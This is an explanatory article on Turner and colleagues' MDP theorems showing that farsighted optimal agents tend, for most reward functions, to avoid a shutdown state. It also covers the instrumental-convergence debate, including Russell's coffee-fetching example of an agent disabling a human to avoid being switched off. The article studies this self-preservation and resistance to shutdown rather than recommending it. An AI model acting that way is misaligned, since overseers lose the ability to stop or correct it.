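# Why farsighted optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown: theorems on recurrent cycles in Markov decision processes

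## Markov decision processes and the question of shutdown

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, that makes a series of choices in a world that responds to each one. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Between 2019 and 2021, Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, and several co-authors used MDPs to study an older worry that a capable enough AI would resist shutdown almost regardless of the goal its designers had given it. They proved that something close to this holds for an idealised agent that always acts optimally and gives the distant future nearly the same weight as the present. The proof relies on the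 fact that an agent usually has several possible futures if it keeps running but only one if it shuts down, and it does not assume that the agent fears death or wants to live.

### States, actions and a small example

An MDP consists of a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities for what happens next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Turner's informal essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* uses the example of the video game Pac-Man, where the state is the game screen, which contains everything relevant to the next move.

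The theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which opens with an environment of eight states, small enough to check by hand. The agent begins at a state called start. It can enter shutdown, which has no exit, or walk into a left room or a right room, neither of which has a way back. Each room has an entrance that leads to two inner states. In the right room, the agent can remain in either inner state or move between them. In the left room, it can remain in only one, because the other sends it straight back. The paper labels the states with arrows, but names in words are easier to follow.

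| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| start | shutdown, left entrance, right entrance |
| shutdown | shutdown only |
| left entrance | left-stay, left-pass |
| left-stay | left-stay, left-pass |
| left-pass | left-stay only |
| right entrance | right-upper, right-lower |
| right-upper | right-upper, right-lower |
| right-lower | right-lower, right-upper |

Every action in this environment has a deterministic outcome, although the theorems also cover environments with chance. Nobody is trying to switch the agent off. Shutdown is one of three options, and avoiding it only means choosing another.

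A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can choose to stay forever, such as left-stay. A terminal state, also called an absorbing state, is one the agent cannot leave, and shutdown is the only example here. Every terminal state is therefore a 1-cycle, but most 1-cycles are not terminal. For example, a robot idling in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle but can still roll away. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the same eight-state environment but reserves "1-cycle" for states that lead only to themselves, which Turner calls terminal states.

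### Policies, rewards and discounting

A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state. For an agent beginning at start, the relevant part of a policy might be "Go right from start, go to right-lower from the right entrance, then stay", but a full policy also specifies actions for states this agent never reaches. In some textbooks, including *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a policy may choose actions at random with set probabilities. Turner and colleagues use only deterministic policies that stay fixed over time. This restriction loses little, since every reward function has at least one optimal policy of this kind. The small environment has 96 such policies. Many of them differ only in their actions at states the agent never visits, so from start they produce just eleven distinct paths: one into shutdown, four through the left room and six through the right room.

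A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every time step it spends there. In the eight-state environment, a reward function is a list of eight numbers, such as 1 for right-lower and 0 for everything else. Some texts, such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attach reward to the transition from one state to the next. Turner attaches it to states, which matters because the proofs swap the rewards of different states. The shutdown state also has a reward, which can be high.

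The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = ½, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore obtains the value

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s) is the reward of state s. There is another way to read γ. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) treats discounting as a fixed chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent drops permanently into a "death" state with no reward. On this reading an agent with γ = 0.99 expects to last about a hundred steps. That death state is only a way to interpret the arithmetic, and it has no connection with the shutdown state in the example, which the agent enters by choice and which may carry reward.

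A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount factor if no other policy obtains a higher value from any state. For example, if the reward is 1 in right-lower and 0 in every other state, and γ = ½, the best plan from start is to go right, continue directly to right-lower and stay there. This plan has a value of ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½. A detour through right-upper delays the reward by one step, which halves the value to ¼. Going left or shutting down has a value of 0.

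The optimal policy can change with the discount factor even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the left entrance has reward 1, right-upper has reward ½ and every other state has 0. The agent can go left and collect the larger reward once, or go right and collect the smaller one at every step after it reaches right-upper. At γ = 0.5, the left is worth 0.5 and the right 0.25, so going left is optimal. At γ = 0.9, the left is worth 0.9 and the right 4.05, so going right is optimal. The two are equal at γ = ⅔, and the right is worth more at every higher discount factor.

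### Where the question came from

The claim that machines would protect themselves is older than the theorems. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design, because sufficiently advanced systems of any kind would have "drives" such as self-preservation, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into what is now called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can often further that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to go on existing even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because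 it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a useful aim without one, as people do when they file their tax returns.

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attacked this line of thought in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people associate intelligence with the urge to survive and dominate because humans acquired both through natural selection. In their view, AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They gave the example of orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance. This is a fair warning against reading human psychology into software, but a weak reply to Bostrom, who had said much the same about evolved motives and whose argument does not depend on them.

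The dispute grew sharper in the comments under LeCun's post about the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a toy MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the environment has a small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy is to press the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" that required neither hatred nor a survival instinct. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguard terms, and that the agent would have no reason to preserve itself once the coffee had arrived anyway. Zador questioned whether disabling the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build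 other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that it plainly was optimal in the MDP as defined.

Both sides had a point, but they were discussing different cases, since LeCun had changed Russell's reward function and Zador had changed his environment. Russell fixed one environment and one reward function and worked out the optimal policy. His example shows that the behaviour can be optimal without any built-in instinct, but not how common such cases are. None of them had a way to tell whether Russell's case was typical, although Zador guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal form a set of practically zero size.

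The dispute continues. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) restates the objection that a survival drive is a human projection. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), however, Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive.

### Asking about many goals in one environment

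Turner was still looking for definitions when the 2019 exchange took place and later judged it badly confused. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner said the participants should have held the environment fixed, stated their beliefs about which objective the agent might have, and then argued about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. Applied to shutdown, this becomes a question with a definite answer: in a given MDP, for how many reward functions do optimal policies avoid the shutdown state?

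The environment has to stay fixed because it determines what each action leads to. If humans can retaliate, that belongs in the transition probabilities, so Zador's objection describes a different MDP with its own answer. The reward function has to vary because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the trivial example of a goal that gives a reward of 1 if the agent dies and 0 otherwise, which makes immediate death optimal. "All agents avoid shutdown" is therefore false, and any true statement has to concern most goals. There is also a practical reason to vary the reward function. People may know where a system will operate without knowing exactly what it will optimise, since developers often add extra rewards to speed up learning or encourage exploration, and nobody knows these details for systems that do not yet exist.

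The theorems use optimal policies as a stand-in for high intelligence. Whether a policy is optimal is a mathematical question, so the theorems can address LeCun and Zador's objection without assuming that agents have a survival instinct. Optimality is a heavy idealisation, though, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

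"Most reward functions" still needs a definition, because even with eight states there are infinitely many ways to assign a reward to each state. One approach is to draw the rewards at random and compute a probability. Turner and colleagues' later approach compares each reward function with the others made by reassigning its rewards to different states.

A cycle is a state or loop of states that the agent can stay in forever. Informally, the main result is that for most reward functions, an optimal policy that barely discounts the future ends up in the larger of two suitably similar sets of cycles. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so it usually forms the smaller set, and most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

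Getting from this result to a claim about machines and off switches takes four assumptions:

1. Some choices are final. In the example no path leads back to start, so the agent's first move settles which cycles it can still reach. Where an agent can undo its moves, a theorem about where it ends up says little about what it does first.
2. The method of counting reward functions is a sensible one. Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every way of dealing the same rewards out among the states, and they concede that designers, who usually try to specify a good reward function, may be likelier to pick some of these than others.
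3. Shutdown is one state. The count depends on how the modeller draws the environment, and a modeller could also represent a switched-off machine by many states, for example one for each condition in which it leaves the world.
4. The environment recurs. With a finite number of states, an agent that follows a fixed policy must sooner or later come back to somewhere it has been, and its long-run reward depends on the states it keeps revisiting. In a world that never returned to the same state there would be no cycles to count.

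## What remains of a policy when the future is barely discounted

For an agent that barely discounts the future, nearly all the value of a policy comes from the cycle in which the agent ends up. To state this mathematically, we first have to separate the states a policy visits from the rewards assigned to those states.

### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues do this with the visit distribution, which lists the agent's expected number of visits to each state, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ. In the eight-state example, one path runs from start to the right entrance, then to right-upper, then to right-lower, where the agent stays. Its visit distribution has 1 for start, γ for the right entrance, γ² for right-upper, γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ³/(1 − γ) for right-lower, and 0 for the other four states. At γ = 0.9, the four nonzero numbers are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29.

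To get the value of the policy, multiply each number by the reward of its state and add up the results:

V = f(s₁)R(s₁) + f(s₂)R(s₂) + …

where f(s) is the visit distribution's number for state s, and the sum runs over all the states. This is the dot product of two vectors, f and R. It is also the discounted sum from before, with its terms grouped by state instead of by time. If the right entrance pays 2, right-lower pays 1 and everything else pays 0, the path above is worth 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 7.29 = 9.09 at γ = 0.9.

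The environment and the policy determine the first vector, and the reward function is the second. The eleven paths from start therefore give eleven vectors, and an optimal agent takes a path whose vector has the largest dot product with the reward vector. The number of reward functions that favour shutdown is then the number of reward vectors whose largest dot product, among the eleven, is with the shutdown path's vector.

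### Letting the discount factor approach 1

For any policy, the numbers in a visit distribution add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). As γ approaches 1, this total grows without limit, and so do values, which makes them hard to compare. Multiplying everything by 1 − γ fixes this, because the numbers then add up to 1 and are shares of the agent's discounted time. For the path to right-lower, the shares are as follows.

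| γ | start | right entrance | right-upper | right-lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.9703 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The agent passes through each of the first three states once, so none of them can have a share larger than 1 − γ, which shrinks to nothing. The share of right-lower is γ³, which approaches 1. A longer path has the same fate. If the agent needed a thousand steps to reach right-lower, its share would be γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which also approaches 1, only much more slowly. (By the same arithmetic, if every step carried a constant risk of shutdown, however small, shutdown would end up with the whole share.)

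When the agent ends in a loop, the states of the loop divide the share. Suppose the agent goes left, enters left-stay and then alternates between left-stay and left-pass. It is in left-stay at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, and in left-pass at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on. Their shares are γ²/(1 + γ) and γ³/(1 + γ), and both approach ½ as γ approaches 1.

In the limit, these shares form the policy's recurrent state distribution (RSD) from that starting state, which is the fraction of time the agent spends, on average, in each state in the long run. When transitions are random, an RSD can cover several cycles even though each run ends up in only one. For example, if an action led to shutdown or to right-lower with equal probability, the RSD would assign ½ to each.

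### The six recurrent state distributions

The eleven paths from start have only six distinct RSDs, because paths that differ only before they reach a cycle have the same limit.

| Long-run shares | Paths from start | Strictly best for some reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| shutdown 1 | 1 | yes |
| left-stay 1 | 2 | yes |
| left-stay ½, left-pass ½ | 2 | yes |
| right-upper 1 | 2 | yes |
| right-lower 1 | 2 | yes |
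| right-upper ½, right-lower ½ | 2 | no |

An RSD is non-dominated if, for at least one reward function, it has a higher long-run reward per step than every other RSD available from the same start. Alternating in the right room does not meet this condition. If the reward is 3 in right-upper and 7 in right-lower, alternating averages 5 per step, while staying in right-lower gives 7. The average of the two rewards never exceeds the larger one, which the agent can get at every step by staying in that state.

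In the left room, the agent can stay in left-stay but not in left-pass, which always sends it back. If left-stay has reward 3 and left-pass has reward 7, alternating again earns 5 per step, but staying in left-stay earns only 3 and no policy earns 7. If left-pass has reward 7 and the other seven states have reward 0, alternating earns 3.5 per step and every other RSD earns 0, so the left loop is non-dominated. Geometrically, the right loop lies halfway between two other RSDs, and the non-dominated RSDs are the corners of the shape that all six span.

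A dominated RSD can tie for the highest reward but is never the only one to achieve it. Turner and colleagues prove that removing all dominated RSDs leaves the highest attainable reward unchanged for every reward function. Excluding them when counting options prevents one from inflating the count for a room by listing ways of moving around in it that never increase the attainable reward.

A 1-cycle that the agent can reach with certainty is never dominated. To see why, suppose the reward is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. An agent that stays there forever earns 1 per step. In any other RSD, the shares also add up to 1, but some of that total belongs to other states, so the agent earns less than 1 per step. The 1-cycle is therefore strictly best for this reward function.

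Shutdown is such a state, so the lemma applies to it as well. The agent must be able to reach the state with certainty. If an agent could reach a vault only by an action that led to shutdown half the time, the lemma would not apply to the vault, because no policy from the start would have an RSD with a share of 1 there.

### Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies

The dot product of an RSD with the rewards is the policy's average reward, its long-run reward per step. A policy is average-optimal if it has the highest possible average reward from every state. This is the criterion Turner and colleagues use when they write γ = 1. (POWER at γ = 1, their measure of how much an agent can achieve from a state, also depends only on the RSDs available there.)

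Rewards received only a finite number of times don't affect the average reward. Suppose right-lower gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0. Eight of the 96 policies are then average-optimal. Four of these take the detour through right-upper when they start from the right entrance, which doesn't lower their average reward. They would still be average-optimal if right-upper carried a penalty of 1,000, because a single penalty spread over infinitely many steps averages to zero. Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe the average criterion as "often too asymptotic" for this kind of reason.

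Blackwell optimality is stricter. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. In the example, the detour lowers the value from start by γ² at any γ, so only the four policies without the detour are Blackwell-optimal. A series of criteria between the two takes more and more account of early gains and losses.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the argument. A policy's value from a given state is a ratio of polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless that difference is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a discount factor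 below 1 above which the ranking of policies from each state never changes. A policy that is optimal just above that point therefore remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies takes at most (2n + 1) × P different values as γ runs from 0 to 1. Here n is the number of states, and P is the number of pairs of distinct visit distributions at each state, summed over all states. In the running example n is 8 and P is 84, so the limit is 1,428. The true number is surely far smaller, but the existence proof requires only that it be finite.

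### From γ = 1 to γ near 1

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem about cycles only for average-optimal policies, and they leave the connection to γ close to 1 as future work. The theorem as proved therefore doesn't cover an agent that discounts at all, even one with γ = 0.999999.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. Once γ exceeds the policy's threshold, its value is at least that of any other policy. This remains true when both values are multiplied by 1 − γ, and these scaled values become average rewards as γ approaches 1. So if one RSD has a strictly higher average reward than all the others, both criteria select it. They can select different RSDs only when two or more tie for the highest average reward.

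The theorem counts reward functions within an orbit, the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting the same rewards among the states. With eight states, an orbit has at most 8! = 40,320 members. Each member has its own threshold below 1, and because an orbit is finite, the largest of these thresholds is also below 1. If no member has a tie between shutdown and the best other cycle, then the number of members for which shutdown is optimal is the same at γ = 1 as at every γ above the largest threshold.

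A similar argument works for rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Ties between different RSDs then have probability zero, and Turner and colleagues show that the probability that a path is optimal converges as γ approaches 1. The probability that shutdown is optimal for a farsighted agent therefore approaches the probability that it is average-optimal.

Ties are harder to dismiss for hand-written reward functions, which often have only two or three distinct values. In the running example, the orbit of the reward function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere has eight members. Under the average criterion, one member makes shutdown optimal and four make staying on optimal. The other three put the reward at start or at an entrance, so every cycle has an average reward of 0 and all of them tie. With any discounting, a reward at an entrance makes it optimal to enter that room.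 Six members then favour staying on, one favours shutdown and one ties, so the average criterion understates how common shutdown avoidance is in this example.

It can also err in the other direction. In a new environment, the agent can either shut down at once or walk down a corridor of ten states that leads to two more, A and B. It can stay in either of these or move between them. A running agent has two 1-cycles and shutdown has one, so the theorem applies. Suppose one of the fourteen states carries a penalty of 1 and the rest give a reward of 0.

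- If the penalty is on shutdown, the agent should walk down the corridor.
- If it is on A, B or start, shutting down and going on are equally good. The agent can avoid A by staying in B, or B by staying in A, and it cannot avoid start at all.
- If it is on one of the ten corridor states, the average criterion again gives a tie, since the agent would pay the penalty only once. But an agent with any γ between 0 and 1 should shut down, because shutting down costs nothing and going on costs something.

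Under the average criterion, one reward function in the orbit favors staying on, none favors shutdown, and thirteen are tied. For every γ below 1, ten favor shutdown, one favors staying on, and three are tied. The theorem therefore does not always carry over to γ near 1, even though the reward functions in each orbit share a common threshold. Turner and colleagues have another result that holds at every discount factor, but it requires the agent's options to match much more closely than they do in this environment.

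How much this matters depends on how seriously one takes exact ties, since a tiny change in the rewards removes them. If A paid 0.001 per step and the penalty sat in the first corridor state, a patient enough agent would accept the penalty and go to A. But it would need a γ above about 0.999, so the change that makes the criteria agree again can also push the threshold very close to 1.

### How close to 1 is close enough

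The corridor also shows how patient an agent has to be when there is no tie. Suppose the reward per step is 0.9 in shutdown, 1 in A, and 0 everywhere else. A has the best average reward, but the agent reaches it ten steps later than it could reach shutdown. Shutting down is worth 0.9γ/(1 − γ) and going to A is worth γ¹¹/(1 − γ). Going to A is better when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.9895. Shutdown is worth 44.1 and A 40.0 at γ = 0.98, compared with 89.1 and 89.5 at γ = 0.99.

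The threshold is high because A's advantage is small. During the ten extra steps, the agent gives up 9 units of reward that shutdown would have provided. It then gains 0.1 per step, so even with no discounting it needs another 90 steps to break even. In general, the threshold is the shutdown reward raised to the power 1/k, where k is the number of extra steps.

| Shutdown pays | 1 extra step | 10 extra steps | 100 extra steps |
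|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.9330 | 0.9931 |
| 0.9 | 0.9000 | 0.9895 | 0.9989 |
| 0.99 | 0.9900 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |

As the shutdown reward approaches 1, the threshold discount factor also approaches 1, even if the corridor has only one state. So no single discount factor below 1 counts as farsighted for all reward functions.

Turner and colleagues prove this point more generally. For any reward function and any two discount factors, they construct a second reward function whose optimal policies at the second discount factor are exactly those of the original at the first. In the earlier example, where the left entrance has reward 1 and right-upper has reward ½, going left is optimal at γ = 0.5. To get the same policies at γ = 0.99, their formula keeps the 1 at the left entrance, lowers right-upper to 0.01 and assigns −0.49 to start, the right entrance and right-lower. Going left is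 then worth 0.5 and going right 0.005. The agent now switches to the right only above γ = 149/150, or about 0.9933, instead of ⅔ with the original rewards. One therefore cannot infer farsighted behaviour from a high γ without knowing something about the rewards.

Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold for a given MDP, with its rewards fixed, the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. They note that earlier authors often confused it with the point after which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. In one of their examples, the agent chooses once among three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The action worth 1 is optimal from γ = ½ onwards, but the third action ties with it at γ = ¾, so the Blackwell discount factor is ¾. They also show that the optimal policy can switch back and forth between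 two policies any number of times, at any chosen discount factors, so knowing which policy is optimal at moderate values of γ may not help predict which is optimal near 1.

A general bound requires restrictions on the rewards and transition probabilities. The usual assumption is that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. Two unequal values then cannot be arbitrarily close, and results from number theory limit how near to 1 the last crossing can be. The bounds have improved greatly in three years. Those below are for a deterministic environment with eight states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, like the running example.

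- The formula of Grand-Clément and Petrik guarantees Blackwell optimality once 1 − γ is below about 10⁻¹⁰², which is useless in practice.
- Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, need 1 − γ to be below 1/308,880.
- Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, need it to be below 1/505, so any γ above about 0.998 is enough.

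These are worst-case guarantees, and a much lower γ may be enough for a particular reward function. For the fourteen-state corridor with rewards of 0, 9 and 10 (the example above multiplied by ten), the newest formula requires 1 − γ to be below about 1/257,000, while the true threshold is about 1/95.

An agent's optimal policy only needs to be average-optimal, a weaker condition than Blackwell optimality, for us to know where the agent ends up. For deterministic environments, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that guarantees this once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³, where n is the number of states. With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, that threshold is 8 million, compared with about 8 × 10²⁹ under the newest general bound for Blackwell optimality. So in a deterministic environment, the patience needed to head for the best cycle grows only moderately with the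 number of states.

Random transitions make the worst case far worse. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent can idle for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 to attempt a climb to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. With eight states and M = 10, the climb requires seven successes in a row, each with probability one in ten, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. Each attempt therefore has a one in ten million chance of success. An agent that keeps trying will eventually reach the top, so trying is average-optimal, but an agent with γ below about 0.9999999 does better to idle. Each state added to the climb divides the largest 1 − γ at which trying is still optimal by another ten.

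## Counting cycles when rewards are independent and identically distributed

In the first results on counting cycles, from the April 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, so the rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). The usual example is the uniform distribution, where each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the only cycles worth ending in are single states (1-cycles), the chance that shutdown is best for a farsighted agent is one divided by the number of 1-cycles it can reach.

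Turner and colleagues assumed IID rewards because the right choice of distribution could otherwise make any part of an environment attractive. For example, if only one state could ever have a reward, most agents would head for that state, and we would learn nothing about the environment from that. With IID rewards, any difference between two options has to come from how the states connect. Critics have attacked the assumption because rewards in real tasks are unlikely to be IID.

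### The lemma and its proof

The result is Lemma 49 of the April 2020 version, which covers deterministic environments. Suppose that every non-dominated path from the agent's starting state, meaning every path that is strictly best for some reward function at some discount factor, ends in a 1-cycle. Let C be the set of 1-cycles the agent can reach and C₁ any part of that set. As γ approaches 1, the probability that the optimal path ends in C₁ approaches

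|C₁| / |C|

where the bars mean the number of 1-cycles in the set.

The proof is short.

1. In the limit, an optimal agent ends in the cycle with the highest average reward. By assumption this is a 1-cycle, and its average reward is just the reward of its one state. The agent therefore ends in whichever state of C has the highest reward.
2. The rewards come from a continuous distribution, so the probability of a tie for the highest is zero.
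3. Swapping the rewards of two states turns one random draw into another that is just as likely, because the rewards are IID. Every state in C therefore has the same chance of holding the highest reward. These chances add up to 1, so each is 1/|C|.
4. Only one state can hold the highest reward, so the chances for the states in C₁ simply add up.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the distance to each cycle. It directly implies Theorem 50: if C₁ has more than K times as many 1-cycles as C₂, where K is at least 1, the best cycle is more than K times as likely to lie in C₁ as in C₂.

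The lemma covers only the limit as γ approaches 1, but a small example shows how the probability changes with γ. An agent can eat candy, which is a terminal state, or wait one step and then choose between two other terminal states, chocolate and a hug. With uniform rewards, the probability that waiting is optimal is ½ + γ/6. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards of candy and the waiting state, so each choice is equally likely to be optimal. The probability rises to 65% at γ = 0.9 and reaches 2/3 in the limit, matching the lemma.

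### Ten squares out of eleven

Turner and colleagues apply the count to a grid world based on one in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has eleven states, and in their version the agent can stay in any of them. The textbook's reward function makes it optimal to avoid one terminal state. A sceptic could argue that another reward function makes it optimal to go there, so whether agents "generally" avoid it is subjective.

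Loops around the grid are dominated, like the loop in the right room of the running example. By the lemma, all eleven 1-cycles are equally likely to be best. The terminal state is therefore best with probability 1/11, and an optimal farsighted agent avoids it with probability 10/11. If that state represents shutdown, each additional 1-cycle in the grid lowers the probability that shutdown is optimal, which tends to zero as the grid grows.

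*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies the same count to Tic-Tac-Toe, with a fixed opponent built into the environment and an agent that can remain in the final position forever. Rewards are random, so these agents are not trying to win. In one position, five of the six available moves end the game at once, while the sixth continues it and leaves five possible final positions. Continuing the game therefore keeps five of the ten reachable final positions available and is optimal with probability 50%, while each move that ends the game is optimal with probability 10%.

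### A loop that counts for less than a whole cycle

The lemma's condition fails in the running example because the left loop is non-dominated but is not a 1-cycle. With uniform rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 113/480, or about 23.5%. Counting 1-cycles would give 1/4, since shutdown is one of four, and counting non-dominated RSDs would give 1/5, since it is one of five.

In the derivation, S, L, P, U and D are the rewards of shutdown, left-stay, left-pass, right-upper and right-lower. The rewards at start and at the two entrances don't affect the average.

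- **Staying in left-stay** is best if L is higher than S, U, D and the loop's average, (L + P)/2. It beats the loop exactly when L is higher than P. So L has to be the highest of five IID rewards, which has probability 1/5, or 96/480.
- **The left loop** is best if P is higher than L and the average A = (L + P)/2 is higher than S, U and D. Three uniform rewards all fall below a given value a with probability a³. The mean of A³ is (¼ + ½ + ½ + ¼)/8 = 3/16, from expanding (L + P)³. Swapping L and P leaves A unchanged, so the cases with P higher than L account for exactly half of this, which is 3/32, or 45/480.
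- **Shutdown, right-upper and right-lower** share the remaining 339/480. Any two of them can exchange rewards without affecting the other options, so each has 113/480.

The left room therefore has 96/480 + 45/480 = 141/480, and the right room has 226/480.

A direct calculation for shutdown gives the same number. If shutdown has reward x, the best average available in the left room is at most x with probability 3x²/2 when x is no more than ½, and with probability 2x − ½ − x²/2 when x is larger. Shutdown beats both right-room states with probability x². Multiplying the two probabilities and integrating over x gives 9/960 from the lower half of the range and 217/960 from the upper half, for a total of 113/480.

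Two small changes to the environment make plain counting work again, and the true values lie between the results.

| Environment | Shutdown | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without left-pass | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| As it stands | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Agent can also stay in left-pass | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The loop adds something to the left room, but much less than another 1-cycle would. The best of several cycles usually has an unusually high average reward, which requires two high rewards for the loop but only one for a single state. The loop also shares one of its two rewards with left-stay, so more than half of its 45/480 comes from cases where left-stay would otherwise be best, rather than one of the other three options.

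The chance that shutdown is best stays between 1/5 and 1/4 for every continuous distribution of IID rewards. It is at least 1/5 because shutdown is best whenever S is the highest of the five rewards, which happens one time in five. It is at most 1/4 because shutdown can be best only when S is higher than L, U and D, which happens one time in four. The exact chance depends on the distribution. For example, if a reward falls below x with probability x² instead of x, high rewards are more common and the chance rises to about 23.8%.

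With fewer competitors, the reward distribution can even decide which option is favoured. For example, an agent might only be able to choose between shutdown and a loop of two states, neither of which it can stay in. With uniform rewards, each option is equally likely to be best. With the x² distribution, shutdown is best about 53% of the time, or nearly 56% if the loop is very long. If low rewards are the common ones instead, the loop is favoured. So there is no general rule for which of two cycles is favoured when their lengths differ. The later theorem avoids this problem by comparing only sets of cycles that match after the states are relabelled.

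### The mistaken claim about power

Turner first hoped for a broader rule than a count of cycles. The original post, from late 2019, stated without conditions that optimal policies tend to seek power. It described an option's chance of being optimal as roughly proportional to the power it contributes. The paper at that time included a theorem on this relationship, titled "Power is roughly instrumentally convergent", and concluded from it that the farsighted optimal policies of most real-world reinforcement learning agents would be malign.

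"Power" here means POWER, the average over random reward functions of the best value the agent can attain from a state, suitably normalised. Near γ = 1, the relevant value is the long-run reward per step. The paper divided a state's POWER among the paths leading from it by crediting each reward function's best value to the path that achieves it. The contribution of a set of paths is therefore

probability that the set contains the optimal path × average value when it does

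When all the non-dominated paths end in 1-cycles, the second factor in the limit is the same for every cycle, namely the expected highest reward among |C| draws, so contribution and probability are exactly proportional. In other environments the second factor varies, but with uniform rewards it lies between ½ and 1. If one set of paths contributes more than 2K times as much power as another, it must therefore be more than K times as likely to contain the optimal path. In the paper's example, an option contributes 100 times as much power, so it must be at least 50 times as likely.

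In the running example, contributions to POWER are only roughly proportional to the probabilities of being optimal. The left room contributes about 0.231 to the POWER of start and shutdown about 0.192, a ratio of 1.20, while the ratio of their probabilities is 1.25. The left room contributes less relative to its probability because the best option there is sometimes its loop, whose average reward when it is best is only about 0.69, compared with about 0.82 for shutdown.

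Rohin Shah, who became a co-author of later versions, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy saw that the theorem did not support Turner's reading. In a follow-up post that December, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that the relationship was "a bit tautological". The inequality was correct, but it could not be used to predict where agents would go, because one of the two factors in an option's contribution is the option's probability, which must be known before the contribution can be calculated.

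A useful prediction would start from the POWER of the states ahead, which does not require knowing which option is likelier to be optimal. Shah suggested an example in which that prediction fails. A student can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but also leaves the option of college afterwards. Trade school has more POWER, since all three careers are reachable from it. With uniform rewards the limiting values are ¾ for trade school and ⅔ for college. But if only the careers carry reward and each is equally likely to be the best, two students in three should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them. (With no discounting at all, the detour would cost nothing and the two routes to a college career would tie.)

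The example showed that agents don't always head for the state with the most power, because the best route also depends on where the agent starts. Turner softened the original post. The remaining claims, that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and put off the end of a Tic-Tac-Toe game, held only in the farsighted limit, where they follow from counting terminal states. In the April 2020 version, the proportionality theorem is in the appendix, and its title refers only to "power contribution" and the probability of being optimal.

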